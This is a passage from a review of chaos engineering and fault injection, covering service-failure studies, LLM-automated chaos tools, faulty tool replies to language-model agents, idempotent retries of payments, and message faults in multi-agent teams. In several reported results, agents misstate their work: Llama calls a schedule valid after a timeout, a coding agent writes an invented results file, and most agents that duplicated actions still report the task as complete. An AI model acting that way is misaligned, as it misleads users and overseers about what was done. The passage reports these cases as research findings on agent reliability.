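| Causes other than error handling | 8% |

In HBase, for example, an operation to split a large table removed the record of the old section before creating the new ones. When the file system returned an error halfway through, the error handler only logged it, and the data was lost. In MapReduce, the code for handling a restarted manager was just a "TODO", and one user had to clean up a cluster of 4,000 machines by hand.

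Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their sample, which leaves out errors that the software handled correctly because nobody files failure reports about them. The 92% therefore does not measure how often error handling works. HBase also accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, so the exact shares could differ in other software.

Basiri and colleagues cite the 92% in their 2017 article as a reason to vary the conditions in an experiment. Yet much of the study's evidence supports simpler tests. Of all 198 failures, 98% could occur on three computers or fewer, and developers could reproduce 77% with a unit test, which exercises a small piece of a program. Most needed two or more events, usually in a particular order that random faults will seldom produce. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and constructing a test that reaches it. They also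 wrote a checker for the simplest mistakes, which found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine distributed systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

Live experiments are still necessary despite these results. The failures came from databases of software bugs, which include few of the incorrect settings that cause trouble in a running service. Several of the problems ChAP found were incorrect settings, such as timeouts of the wrong length. But a team that has never tested its error handlers can find many serious problems without putting customers at risk.

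### Objections to live experiments

Customers have not agreed to have their service broken, and the limits on an experiment reduce the harm but do not remove it. Alvaro and colleagues defend tests in production even for companies that have a good test copy of their system, because only real customers' devices show whether customers could use the service. They accept that the right balance between better measurements and possible harm differs between companies. Many practitioners seem not to experiment on the live system. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering in practice, found plenty of sources on defining normal service and forming a hypothesis, but surprisingly few on running experiments in production.

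The faults themselves can also be too simple. FIT can make a call fail or delay it, but it can produce only one type of error at each point. Netflix once ran an experiment in which a service returned errors, and the rest of the system handled them. In a later incident, all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other services use to find them, which the experiment had not covered. Alvaro and Tymon reply that testers need not imitate every cause, because every cause reaches the caller as an error, a corrupted reply or a delay. This is reasonable for crashes and slow networks, but less convincing for the silently corrupted data that Natella and colleagues found so often, because testers have to think of the corruption before they can write a small test for it.

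A third complaint is that chaos experiments only confirm what engineers already know. Alvaro and Tymon consider manual chaos engineering fatally flawed because it depends on rare experts who study a system and guess where it is weak. Netflix's automatic selection has a different bias. It prioritizes connections with many requests and many retries, but excludes any that lack a fallback or that engineers already know to be essential. The system should pass nearly all the remaining experiments.

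Some of the experiments failed nevertheless, revealing the wrong timeouts and also services that were more important to the business than their owners had intended. Passing an experiment is also somewhat useful in a system that changes hundreds of times a day, because last month's result may no longer hold. The lineage method answers the complaint better, since it searches for combinations that could defeat every known fallback.

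The effort required may be a more practical obstacle. When Netflix first offered ChAP to its teams, only a few used it regularly. After the central team began generating experiments automatically, one of its members had to check every apparent weakness by hand, because false alarms would have made the other teams lose confidence in the results.

### Current tools and language models

Many companies now run their services on Kubernetes, a system that starts programs on a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes chaos engineering for Kubernetes as a mature field and names three main tools: Chaos Mesh, LitmusChaos and Gremlin, a commercial product that shares its name with the 2016 research framework. Chaos Mesh can stop programs, disrupt the network or storage, and give programs the wrong time. Other tools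 apply chaos engineering to language-model agents. AgentChaos, for example, alters the model's replies.

Language models can now plan the experiments too. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose cloud failures, uses Gemini 3 Pro to write a plan for each fault. The benchmark's software confirms that the system is healthy before injecting the fault. Afterwards it checks that the fault took effect, because Kubernetes may repair or hide the damage.

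*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) introduces ChaosEater, which automates the whole cycle. Language models read the system's configuration files, choose measures of normal service and write a short test script for each. They invent a plausible scenario, such as a rush of shoppers on Black Friday, and translate it into faults for Chaos Mesh. The scripts run before, during and after the faults, and whether the system passes depends only on their results, not on a model's assessment. If a script fails, a model looks for the cause and rewrites the configuration, and the experiment runs again until every script passes.

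Kikuta and colleagues tested ChaosEater five times on each of two systems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first was a single web server they had set never to restart after a crash. ChaosEater corrected this in all five runs, which on average cost $0.21 and took 11 minutes. The second was a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which only the website's front end lacked a spare copy. ChaosEater added the missing copy in four of five runs, averaging $0.84 and 25 minutes per run. In the fifth, it completed an experiment that the system passed and left the weakness in place.

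The low cost could help with the shortage of experts that Alvaro and Tymon describe. But an experienced engineer or a simple checker could have found both weaknesses in the configuration files without injecting any faults. The study does not establish whether a language model can find failures that require several faults at once, as the lineage method did at Netflix. ChaosEater can change only configuration files, not application code, and Kikuta and colleagues restrict it to development environments because of security concerns.

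## Faulty tool replies to a language-model agent

When one of Netflix's services fails, the program that called it follows rules its developers wrote, such as a timeout or a fallback. An agent has few such rules, so the model's output determines whether the agent retries, uses another tool, stops, or carries on as if nothing were wrong.

### Drawing a fault for each call

The injector in *ReliabilityBench*, like MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools. Aayush Gupta gives a short algorithm for it. The tester first chooses a fault profile, which lists the possible faults and how often each should occur. For each call, the injector draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select a fault from the profile, or none. There are three possible results:

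- If it selects no fault, the tool runs and the agent receives the real reply.
- If it selects a fault that a retry can overcome, such as a timeout, the agent receives an error message and the tool does not run.
- If it selects any other fault, such as a renamed field or an out-of-date record, the tool runs and the injector alters its reply.

Gupta's medium profile puts a fault on 17.5% of calls. A quarter of these are timeouts and a quarter are temporary rate limits, where the tool refuses a call because it has received too many. The rest are partial replies, changed formats and old data. If the draws are independent, the chance that a run with $n$ calls meets at least one fault is

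$$1 - 0.825^n,$$

which is 32% for two calls and 62% for five. A long task can therefore look more fragile than a short one even if the agent handles each fault equally well.

Gupta also tested some of the faults separately, in 80 runs each. The agents completed 79 runs when timeouts were the only fault injected, 78 when partial replies were and 75 when rate limits were. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but chance could easily produce a gap of four runs. The benchmark's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

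In this test, the tool never runs when the agent receives a timeout, so a retry can do no harm. In real use, a timeout can also arrive after the tool has acted, so a retry could repeat the action.

### Visible errors and plausible wrong replies

Some faulty replies announce a problem, while others look like normal results.

| Fault | What the agent reads | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A message that no reply arrived in time | Explicit |
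| Rate limit | Error code 429, often with a time to wait | Explicit |
| Server error | Error code 500 or 503 | Explicit |
| Refused permission | Error code 403 | Explicit |
| Missing or renamed field | A record in an unexpected format | Visible if the agent knows the format |
| Old record | A well-formed but outdated value | At most a date |
| Empty result | No entries, and no error | None |
| False confirmation | A success message, although nothing changed | None |

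The fault in He and colleagues' airline test is a false confirmation. Explicit tool errors are common even in successful runs. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, recorded at least one tool error in 94% of the runs that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code passed and in 81% of those it did not.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compares how agents handle the two groups. A live tool may answer differently from one run to the next, so a tester who repeats a task with a fault cannot be sure that the fault caused any change in behaviour. AgentCheck first runs the task without a fault and stores every reply under the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. In the next run it answers matching calls from the store and changes exactly one reply. Calls that are not in the store go to the live tool. A further run can repeat the same fault with a proposed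 remedy in place.

Mazumder and Lia tested five configurations on 120 scenarios. Forty scenarios contained execution faults, namely timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed formats. Another forty contained corrupted data: an old value, contradictory values from two tools, an answer to a different question, or an empty result. (The other forty were attacks.)

| Configuration | Execution faults passed (of 40) | Corrupted data passed (of 40) |
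|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

The five configurations together passed 92% of the tests with execution faults and 48% of those with corrupted data. All five passed every test with a changed format, so a renamed field was easier to notice than an old value. In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent figure for India's population, and the injector replaced the 2024 figure with the 2011 census figure. Although the tool's reply included the year, three configurations presented 1.21 billion as the current population, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave about 1.43 billion.

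Mazumder and Lia wrote the corrupted-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Most of the models are also old. Even so, the large gap within each configuration is good evidence that testing these agents with only explicit errors would overestimate their robustness.

An agent can also answer dishonestly when the error is visible. When a schedule-checking tool timed out, Llama told the user that the schedule was valid. Adding an automatic retry raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. The retry did not help with old data, where the score went from 4 to 3, because an old record does not trigger a retry. The score on refused permissions also rose from 3 to 10, probably because the test changes only one reply, so the repeated call succeeds. A real refusal would usually last until somebody granted access.

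### Faults that persist

Iannillo and colleagues made the duration of a fault configurable in MCP-Injector. A transient fault affects one call, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault affects every later matching call. All three can produce the same error message, so the agent often cannot tell whether a retry is worthwhile.

The frequency of each combination of fault and duration came from the collected discussion threads. Explicit errors made up 71% of the profile, wrong or malformed replies 19%, and late or missing replies 10%. Permanent faults made up 91% of the profile and an even larger share of the faults that occurred in the experiment (1,896 of 1,905), because a permanent fault recurred at each call while an intermittent one seldom did.

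The experiment had 1,350 runs. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (about 20 and 120 billion parameters), each attempted 25 tasks in LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and a planning loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench. In each of these agent frameworks, they attempted every task three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through, and with faults. A third model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers, and unfinished runs under faults scored zero.

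The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Most runs still finished, and the score fell by 57% among those that finished under both conditions, so the faults mainly caused poor answers rather than crashes.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because no agent can report live data from a tool that always returns an error. The score fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do without a tool. In one conversion run, the agent worked out every answer from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The overall drop therefore reflects both how much the tasks depended on the tools and how the agents handled the faults.

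The larger model showed no advantage in fault tolerance. The share of its normal score that it kept under faults was 0.009 lower than the smaller model's (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.39 to 0.37). The average score under faults was only about 0.4 of the normal one, so the interval allows a considerable difference in either direction. The larger model also met more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9) and finished slightly fewer runs (91% against 96%).

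These results come from two models of one family, each limited to a 16,000-token context, and almost all involve permanent faults. This is too little evidence to conclude that more capable models generally handle faults no better than less capable ones. The wide range of scores in AgentCheck suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot.

The framework may matter too. Agents in LangChain lost 4.3 points under faults, and those in the other two frameworks lost almost a point more. The evidence for this difference is weak, partly because the planning loop received 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for the OpenAI framework. After a failure, the planning loop usually switched to another tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools and answered.

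### How the error reaches the model

Frameworks also differ in how they present a tool's error to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether this changes what the model does next, using errors with a clear correct response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the argument after an error that identifies a wrong one, and stop and tell the user after a refusal it cannot resolve.

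When the error stayed in the message that holds the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of six models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always took the right action after temporary and correctable errors.

This change made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to keep calling the tool after a refusal. Even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect in any of 60 cases. Moving the instruction to a new user message after the failed exchange made the model stop in 59 of 60 cases.

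A second study compared these arrangements in 13 models, using identical notes. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original error message, in 2% when the failed exchange was missing, and in 100% when the exchange remained and the note followed in a new message. The other models' results varied much less between arrangements. Without the two Llama models, keeping the exchange was on average almost no better than removing it. The notes included advice on what to do, so these tests measure how well a model follows advice in each position, not whether it can diagnose the error alone.

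Woo and colleagues then built the new-message arrangement into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, a public benchmark with injected tool faults. It raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software had to recognise each kind of error from its wording and gave the right advice for only 30% of them. When the tester told the software the exact kind of fault, success rose by another 17 to 19 points. The arrangement had no measurable effect on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

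In a small trial with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent did so in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a results file whose contents it must have invented.

An injector that presents errors differently from the deployed system may therefore give a misleading result, even if the wording is the same. The advice also has to suit the tool. For temporary errors, the model gets a note that a retry should succeed. Woo and colleagues warn that this is safe only if repeating the call does no harm, as when it only reads data. Repeating a payment could charge the payer twice.

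### A payment that times out after it went through

Suppose an agent calls `pay_invoice`, the service takes the money, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout message, which it would also receive if the request had never reached the service or the service were still processing it.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes an agent can make when it does not know whether a payment went through. It may pay again and so pay twice, or assume the payment succeeded and leave the invoice unpaid. It may also request a refund to be safe and get back money it never paid, unless the refund tool first checks whether the payment exists.

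A request key, also called an idempotency key, can make it safe to retry a payment. The key is a unique code for one intended payment. The service stores it with the result, and if the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of charging again.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, judge an agent's choice by working out its result in every situation that could lie behind the message. This prevents an agent from getting credit for a risky retry that happened to turn out well. Applied to the invoice, their method gives the following numbers of payments:

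| Agent's next step | Request never arrived | Payment made, confirmation lost | Payment still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again with no key or a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check the records, and pay again if the payment is missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pay again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assume the payment succeeded | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row assumes that the records are up to date and that the agent looks before a payment in progress has finished.

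### Why checking first can fail

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested these situations with nine recent models in 25,930 runs. The agents worked with simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar jobs. An injector applied twelve kinds of fault, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. Some faults gave the agent the same message and differed only in whether the action had happened.

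More capable models did better when an action had gone through but its confirmation was missing. The six strongest, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked the records after a timeout and duplicated the action in 0.5% of these runs, while two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

When the original request was still in progress, the strong models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74%. In that case the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

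Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Suppose the call times out at time $t_0$, and the agent follows a rule that always gets the invoice paid within a further time $T$ if the original request never arrived. In that case the agent must pay again by $t_0 + T$. Now suppose the original request is in fact still in progress and will complete after a delay $\delta$, and that new payments take a time $\lambda$ to appear in the records. If

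$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

every check before the second payment gives the same answer as if the request had never arrived. The agent therefore pays again, and the original payment then goes through as well.

Waiting helps only if the agent waits long enough. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited one hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

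Being able to look up their actions even made some agents less careful. The strong models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up but only 13% of those they couldn't, because without records they usually asked a human operator. Li also tried a safeguard that told the model a check would run before any repeated request. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%.

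Automatic retries in the software below the model were worse still, cutting the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated completed actions before the model saw any error. The same kind of remedy had given Llama a perfect score for timeouts in AgentCheck. To find out whether retries are safe, a tester has to inject timeouts both before and after the action takes effect and count how many times the action is carried out.

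Neither the agent's final message nor the final state reliably shows a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. Li's ledger also counts a double charge that the agent later refunds, which a check of the final balance would miss. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) extends an existing benchmark with a separate check for repeated writes, because a run can pass the original evaluation despite such a mistake. When a write in its tests returned an error without showing whether it had taken effect, the weakest group of models failed 34% of the tasks they could otherwise do.

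### What a request key prevents

Few of Li's simulated services accepted keys at first. Li then changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat could include a key, and reran the tests with four models.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, but the agent saw a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Completed, but the agent saw a server error | 21% | 6% |
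| Completed only after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that did not use the keys properly. When requests completed only after the timeout, 432 retries with the original key caused no duplicates. Of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key, 68% caused a duplicate. Agents made up a new key for two retries, and both caused duplicates.

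A model can also choose the wrong key if it sees more than one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, a valid key and an irrelevant one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when they labelled the irrelevant key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time. Li suggests that the program around the model should keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry.

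That program also has to create the key correctly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. The program should compute such a key once and store it, because recomputing it in the next block would produce a different key and allow a second payment. But two separate payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one block would get the same key, and the service would make only one of them.

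Keys also expire, after 24 hours in the service that Liu and colleagues simulated. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an expired key does not justify a retry.

All of this depends on the service accepting keys. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov note that this mark is only a hint and does not supply a key. They examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public servers, and 26% had none of the protocol's standard hints. The figure was 47% without one publisher that accounted for 45% of the tools. Some of those tools may still accept keys, but an agent would have to learn that from each tool's documentation.

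### What a key leaves unresolved

An idempotency key can prevent a second payment, but it doesn't establish whether the first one happened. Xu (2026) demonstrated this difference in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* with a program that carries out an agent's actions. The full version records each action before starting it, sends a stable key that the target system checks, and queries the target after a crash to find out whether the action took effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

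Xu replayed 96 stored model responses through several versions of the program and interrupted the runs with ten kinds of fault, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 trials with a confirmed crash or repeated request, the simpler versions, which had no protection against repeats, duplicated 117 actions, while the full version duplicated none. With only reconciliation removed, the program still duplicated no actions, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after the action, it could not determine on restarting whether the action had happened.

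This is consistent with Li's proof that an agent can get exactly one payment by repeating the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation, because Xu's program reports the outcome of an unfinished action as unknown instead of resending it. A key makes it safe to resend the request, but someone still has to resend it or look up the result. Resending reveals the outcome only if the service returns the original result. If the service silently ignores a repeated key, it makes no second payment, but the agent still does not know whether the invoice has been paid.

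On Linux, Xu's program completed about 42 actions a second with full protection, compared with 319 for the simplest version. The full version also doesn't mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of it, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. These results could be quite different in other systems, because Xu built the target system as well as the program, ran each trial on a single computer, and had only 42 distinct actions to replay.

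## Lost, partial and altered messages between agents

The agents in the previous section worked alone. In a team, an agent often depends on another agent's report of something that only the other agent has seen, such as a web page. If part of that report is lost, there may be no error code or failed call to alert the receiving agent.

Owotogbe (2025), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, proposed testing teams of LLM agents the way Netflix tests its services, by simulating failed agents, delayed messages and other disruptions. The paper was a plan for a doctoral project and had no results on agents yet. Several groups have since run such experiments, including Zhou and colleagues, who tested messages in detail over more than 29,000 runs.

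### Where the faults enter

In the teams that Zhou and colleagues built, a job passes through four points at which a tester could intervene:

- **Task dispatch:** the controlling program gives the job to the first agent.
- **Action request:** an agent asks for a piece of work, such as a tool call.
- **Observation:** the result comes back from the tool or website.
- **Evidence handoff:** the worker passes its findings to the agent that checks them or makes the decision.

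They injected faults at the last three. A lost task dispatch would only have stopped the team from starting.

The injector acts after the sender has produced a message and before the receiver reads it. It does not alter the tools or the traffic to the model provider. Runs without injected faults pass through the same injector, which leaves their messages unchanged.

For each fault, the researchers recorded the cause, what the receiving agent saw, the effect on the agent team's work and the task's outcome. When they slowed the network by a fixed amount, the message arrived late in 58.3% of runs and missed its deadline in the other 41.7%. In 36% of the 3,600 runs with a disturbed network, the receiving agent saw none of the tracked symptoms. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text, presumably because network software discards damaged packets and requests them again. Duplicated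 packets did not produce duplicated messages, but retries by the software above the network always did.

A tester who only disturbs the network will therefore rarely produce an altered message. To study such messages, Zhou and colleagues changed them directly.

### A clean run for every faulty one

The main experiment used 100 tasks from five sets: shopping in an online store, administering one, answering questions about a forum, repairing code, and office work in a simulated company. Three models attempted them: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agents worked in three layouts, set up with AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams.

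- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker's evidence goes to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence and does both the checking and the deciding.
- **Flat:** the layout is the same as Sequential, except that the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.

Each combination ran three times under each of seven conditions. One condition had no fault, and in another an action request was lost. In the other five, the evidence was lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date. This makes 100 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 18,900 runs, of which 16,200 had a scheduled fault. Of those, 318 never reached the injection point, which left 15,882 applied faults.

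Zhou and colleagues calculated a loss relative to the matched clean runs:

$$L = \frac{\text{faulty runs that failed although the clean run succeeded}}{\text{faulty runs whose clean run succeeded}}.$$

Suppose a team solves eight of ten tasks in clean runs, and six of those eight fail when a fault is present. The loss is 6/8, or 75%, whatever happens on the other two tasks. Chance still affects this measure. If a team solves each task on 80% of its attempts, the measured loss will be about 20% even if the fault is harmless, because a fifth of repeat attempts fail.

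The loss was between 96.5% and 97.2% in the Sequential and Hierarchical layouts, which is far too high to be due to chance. In the Flat layout, it ranged from 36.8% to 61.6%, depending on the model.

Of all the applied faults, 89.4% had a recorded consequence for the team's work and 80.2% ended in task failure. In 1,457 runs, the team succeeded despite a recorded consequence. The overall failure rate depends heavily on the choice of team layouts. Under faults, 53.0% of runs succeeded in the Flat layout, compared with 3.3% in the Sequential and 3.2% in the Hierarchical. The failure rate would have been 47% with only Flat teams and about 97% without them.

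### Failures without a warning

Complete detection records were available for 8,335 of the failures, roughly two thirds. Of these, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, and this percentage varied greatly with the kind of fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Altered evidence | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost action request | 2.3% |
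| Lost evidence | 0% |
| Evidence past its deadline | 0% |

The surrounding program detects a missing message because the next agent has nothing to work on, but an incomplete message can cause a silent failure because the agent still has something to process. Incomplete evidence alone accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures.

In one of the forum tasks, for example, the worker found the answer and wrote up its evidence. The injector removed three required fields from the message but left it in a valid format, so the verifier's software could still read it. Under the rules of the test, the verifier should have rejected the message, but it accepted it. No agent reported a problem, and the evaluator marked the run as a failure.

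The team's answer was correct, however. Success on tasks of this kind may also require that the delivered evidence support the answer. The incomplete evidence would have mattered to a user who had to justify the answer later, but not to one who only wanted the answer. The high failure rates in this experiment therefore do not mean that the teams gave wrong answers that often.

It also matters which part of a message is missing. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) sorted the sentences in agents' messages into five categories, including answers, reasoning and verification, and removed one category at a time. Performance fell significantly when they removed reasoning or verification. They replaced each removed passage with a placeholder, so the receiving agent, unlike the forum verifier, had a sign that something was missing.

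Chun and Ahmed also found that agents rarely check each other's work unless their roles require it. In teams set up as a debate, between 30% and 44% of messages contained some verification, compared with at most 1.2% in a plain chain of identical agents.

### Getting the information a second time

The same fault can have no effect at one point and make the task fail at another. The following table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on the shop administration tasks when one message was lost, counting only cases where the run without faults had succeeded.

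| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence handoff | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker reads tables from the administration site in a loop, so it often gets another chance after losing an observation. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs with a lost observation in the Sequential and Hierarchical layouts. A later table arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. The loop ends before the evidence handoff, and the team didn't call another tool in any of the 110 matching runs with lost evidence.

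The forum, code-repair and office tasks had no such loop. No team in any layout succeeded on them after losing an action request or an observation.

The kind of task also determined which fault did most harm. In the Flat layout, the failure rates were as follows:

| Tasks | Altered evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
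| Code repair | 3.1% | 100% |

Altered evidence appears more dangerous than missing evidence in the shopping tasks but less dangerous in code repair, so a tester's conclusion would depend on which tasks they used. This is partly because the tasks define success differently. The forum, office and code-repair tasks require explicit evidence for the final decision, so removing a field can make them fail. In a shopping task, the agent may already have completed the action on the website when the fault alters the evidence for it. The run then counts as a failure even though the website is in the right state.

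### Did the layout matter more than the model?

Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 faulty cases across all three layouts and all three models. Changing the layout to Flat turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures into successes, while changing the model did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%. They conclude that switching models does little against communication faults compared with changing how information is routed.

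The results follow largely from the experiment's design. In the Flat layout, the direct branch carried a copy of the evidence made before the injector acted, so the deciding agent still had the evidence when the injector deleted it on its way to the verifier. In these cases, success was 66.5 percentage points higher than in Sequential, with 584 failures recovered and no new ones. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, both routes depended on the same missing information, and the advantage was less than 0.7 points.

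In the Sequential layout, a better model could not have recovered the lost evidence, because the deciding agent received nothing after the loss and the team made no further tool calls. Even if the model guessed the right answer, the run could still count as a failure because the evidence had not been delivered. The comparison is therefore between giving a team the missing information and giving it a different model without that information.

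The experiment also does not isolate the effect of model capability, because all three models are relatively small or inexpensive and they ran on different providers' systems.

An intact copy of the evidence did not always prevent failure. When the injector altered the evidence instead of deleting it, the deciding agent received two conflicting versions, and the Flat layout's advantage over Sequential fell to 42.3 points. When the evidence was incomplete, every code-repair run failed even though a complete copy had also reached the deciding agent. Silent failures were almost as common in the Flat layout (16.6% of runs) as in the Sequential one (17.6%). They made up 51.6% of all failures in the Flat layout, compared with 18.6% in Sequential, because the Flat layout prevented so many of the other failures.

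A layout's name is a poor guide to its robustness. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested teams built on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They inserted errors into one agent's messages or rewrote its instructions so that it made mistakes. Performance fell least in hierarchical teams, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones. Their hierarchical teams had several agents working on the same problem, so the agent at the top could compare answers. In Zhou and colleagues' Hierarchical layout, however, the supervisor heard from only one worker and had no other answer to compare.

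Both results make sense if the outcome depends on whether the deciding agent has another source, but the two studies provide different kinds of source. The Flat layout sends one worker's evidence by two routes, much as a TTP/C node sends each frame on two channels. This protects against a damaged message, but if the worker misreads the web page, both copies contain the same mistake. Several agents working independently can catch both problems, but they have to do the work several times.

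### Resending and rechecking

A developer can also add protection without changing the layout. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds in a separate study of 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends unanswered requests and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks the evidence against a list of what the task requires and, if something is missing or inconsistent, fetches the information again.

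The two kinds of protection fixed entirely different failures. Of 106 failures in unprotected runs, execution protection (resending messages and removing duplicates) fixed 67.9%, and evidence protection (checking the evidence) fixed the remaining 32.1%. Execution protection raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. Evidence protection raised it from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when evidence had the wrong identity attached.

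The perfect scores come from a narrow set of tasks and from faults the protection was designed for. On a sample of forum tasks, evidence protection raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was incomplete and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. Runs without injected faults also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so protection restored the success rate to its fault-free level but did not prevent the team's ordinary failures. It also requires someone to specify what valid evidence must contain, which is harder for an open-ended research question than for a form with fixed fields.

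Final success rates alone would not have shown much of what evidence protection achieved. In one test of the Flat layout, every unprotected run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted faulty evidence. Those runs still succeeded because a second, intact copy of the evidence was available. Protection eliminated these wrong acceptances, which matters if a later change to the team removes the second copy.

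Fetching the information again works only if the new message arrives undamaged. The researchers tested this limit by making a corrupting fault more widespread. The table gives the number of successes in 18 runs, with and without both kinds of protection.

| Messages the fault reached | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and the recovery messages | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
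| Every route for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Once the fault affected every route, neither protection nor the extra branch helped. Resending the damaged evidence does not help either, because the copy contains the same damage, so the team has to go back to the source. A test that damages only one message, as most in the main experiment did, is a poor guide to a persistent fault, such as a bug in the software that formats every message.

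The protection need not add much overhead when nothing is wrong. A team that fetched the evidence again only after a failed check made two fewer web requests per clean run than a team that always fetched it again, a reduction of about 15% in the Sequential layout and 13% in the Flat one. Clean runs succeeded equally often either way.

### Duplicated messages and instructions to trust

Other tools inject faults at different points in a team of agents and produce different results. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 kinds of fault. Some rewrite the agents' instructions or the user's request, others rewrite an agent's output before another agent or a tool receives it, and others change only where and how often messages are sent. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the team still solves with one, which is nearly one minus Zhou and colleagues'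 loss.

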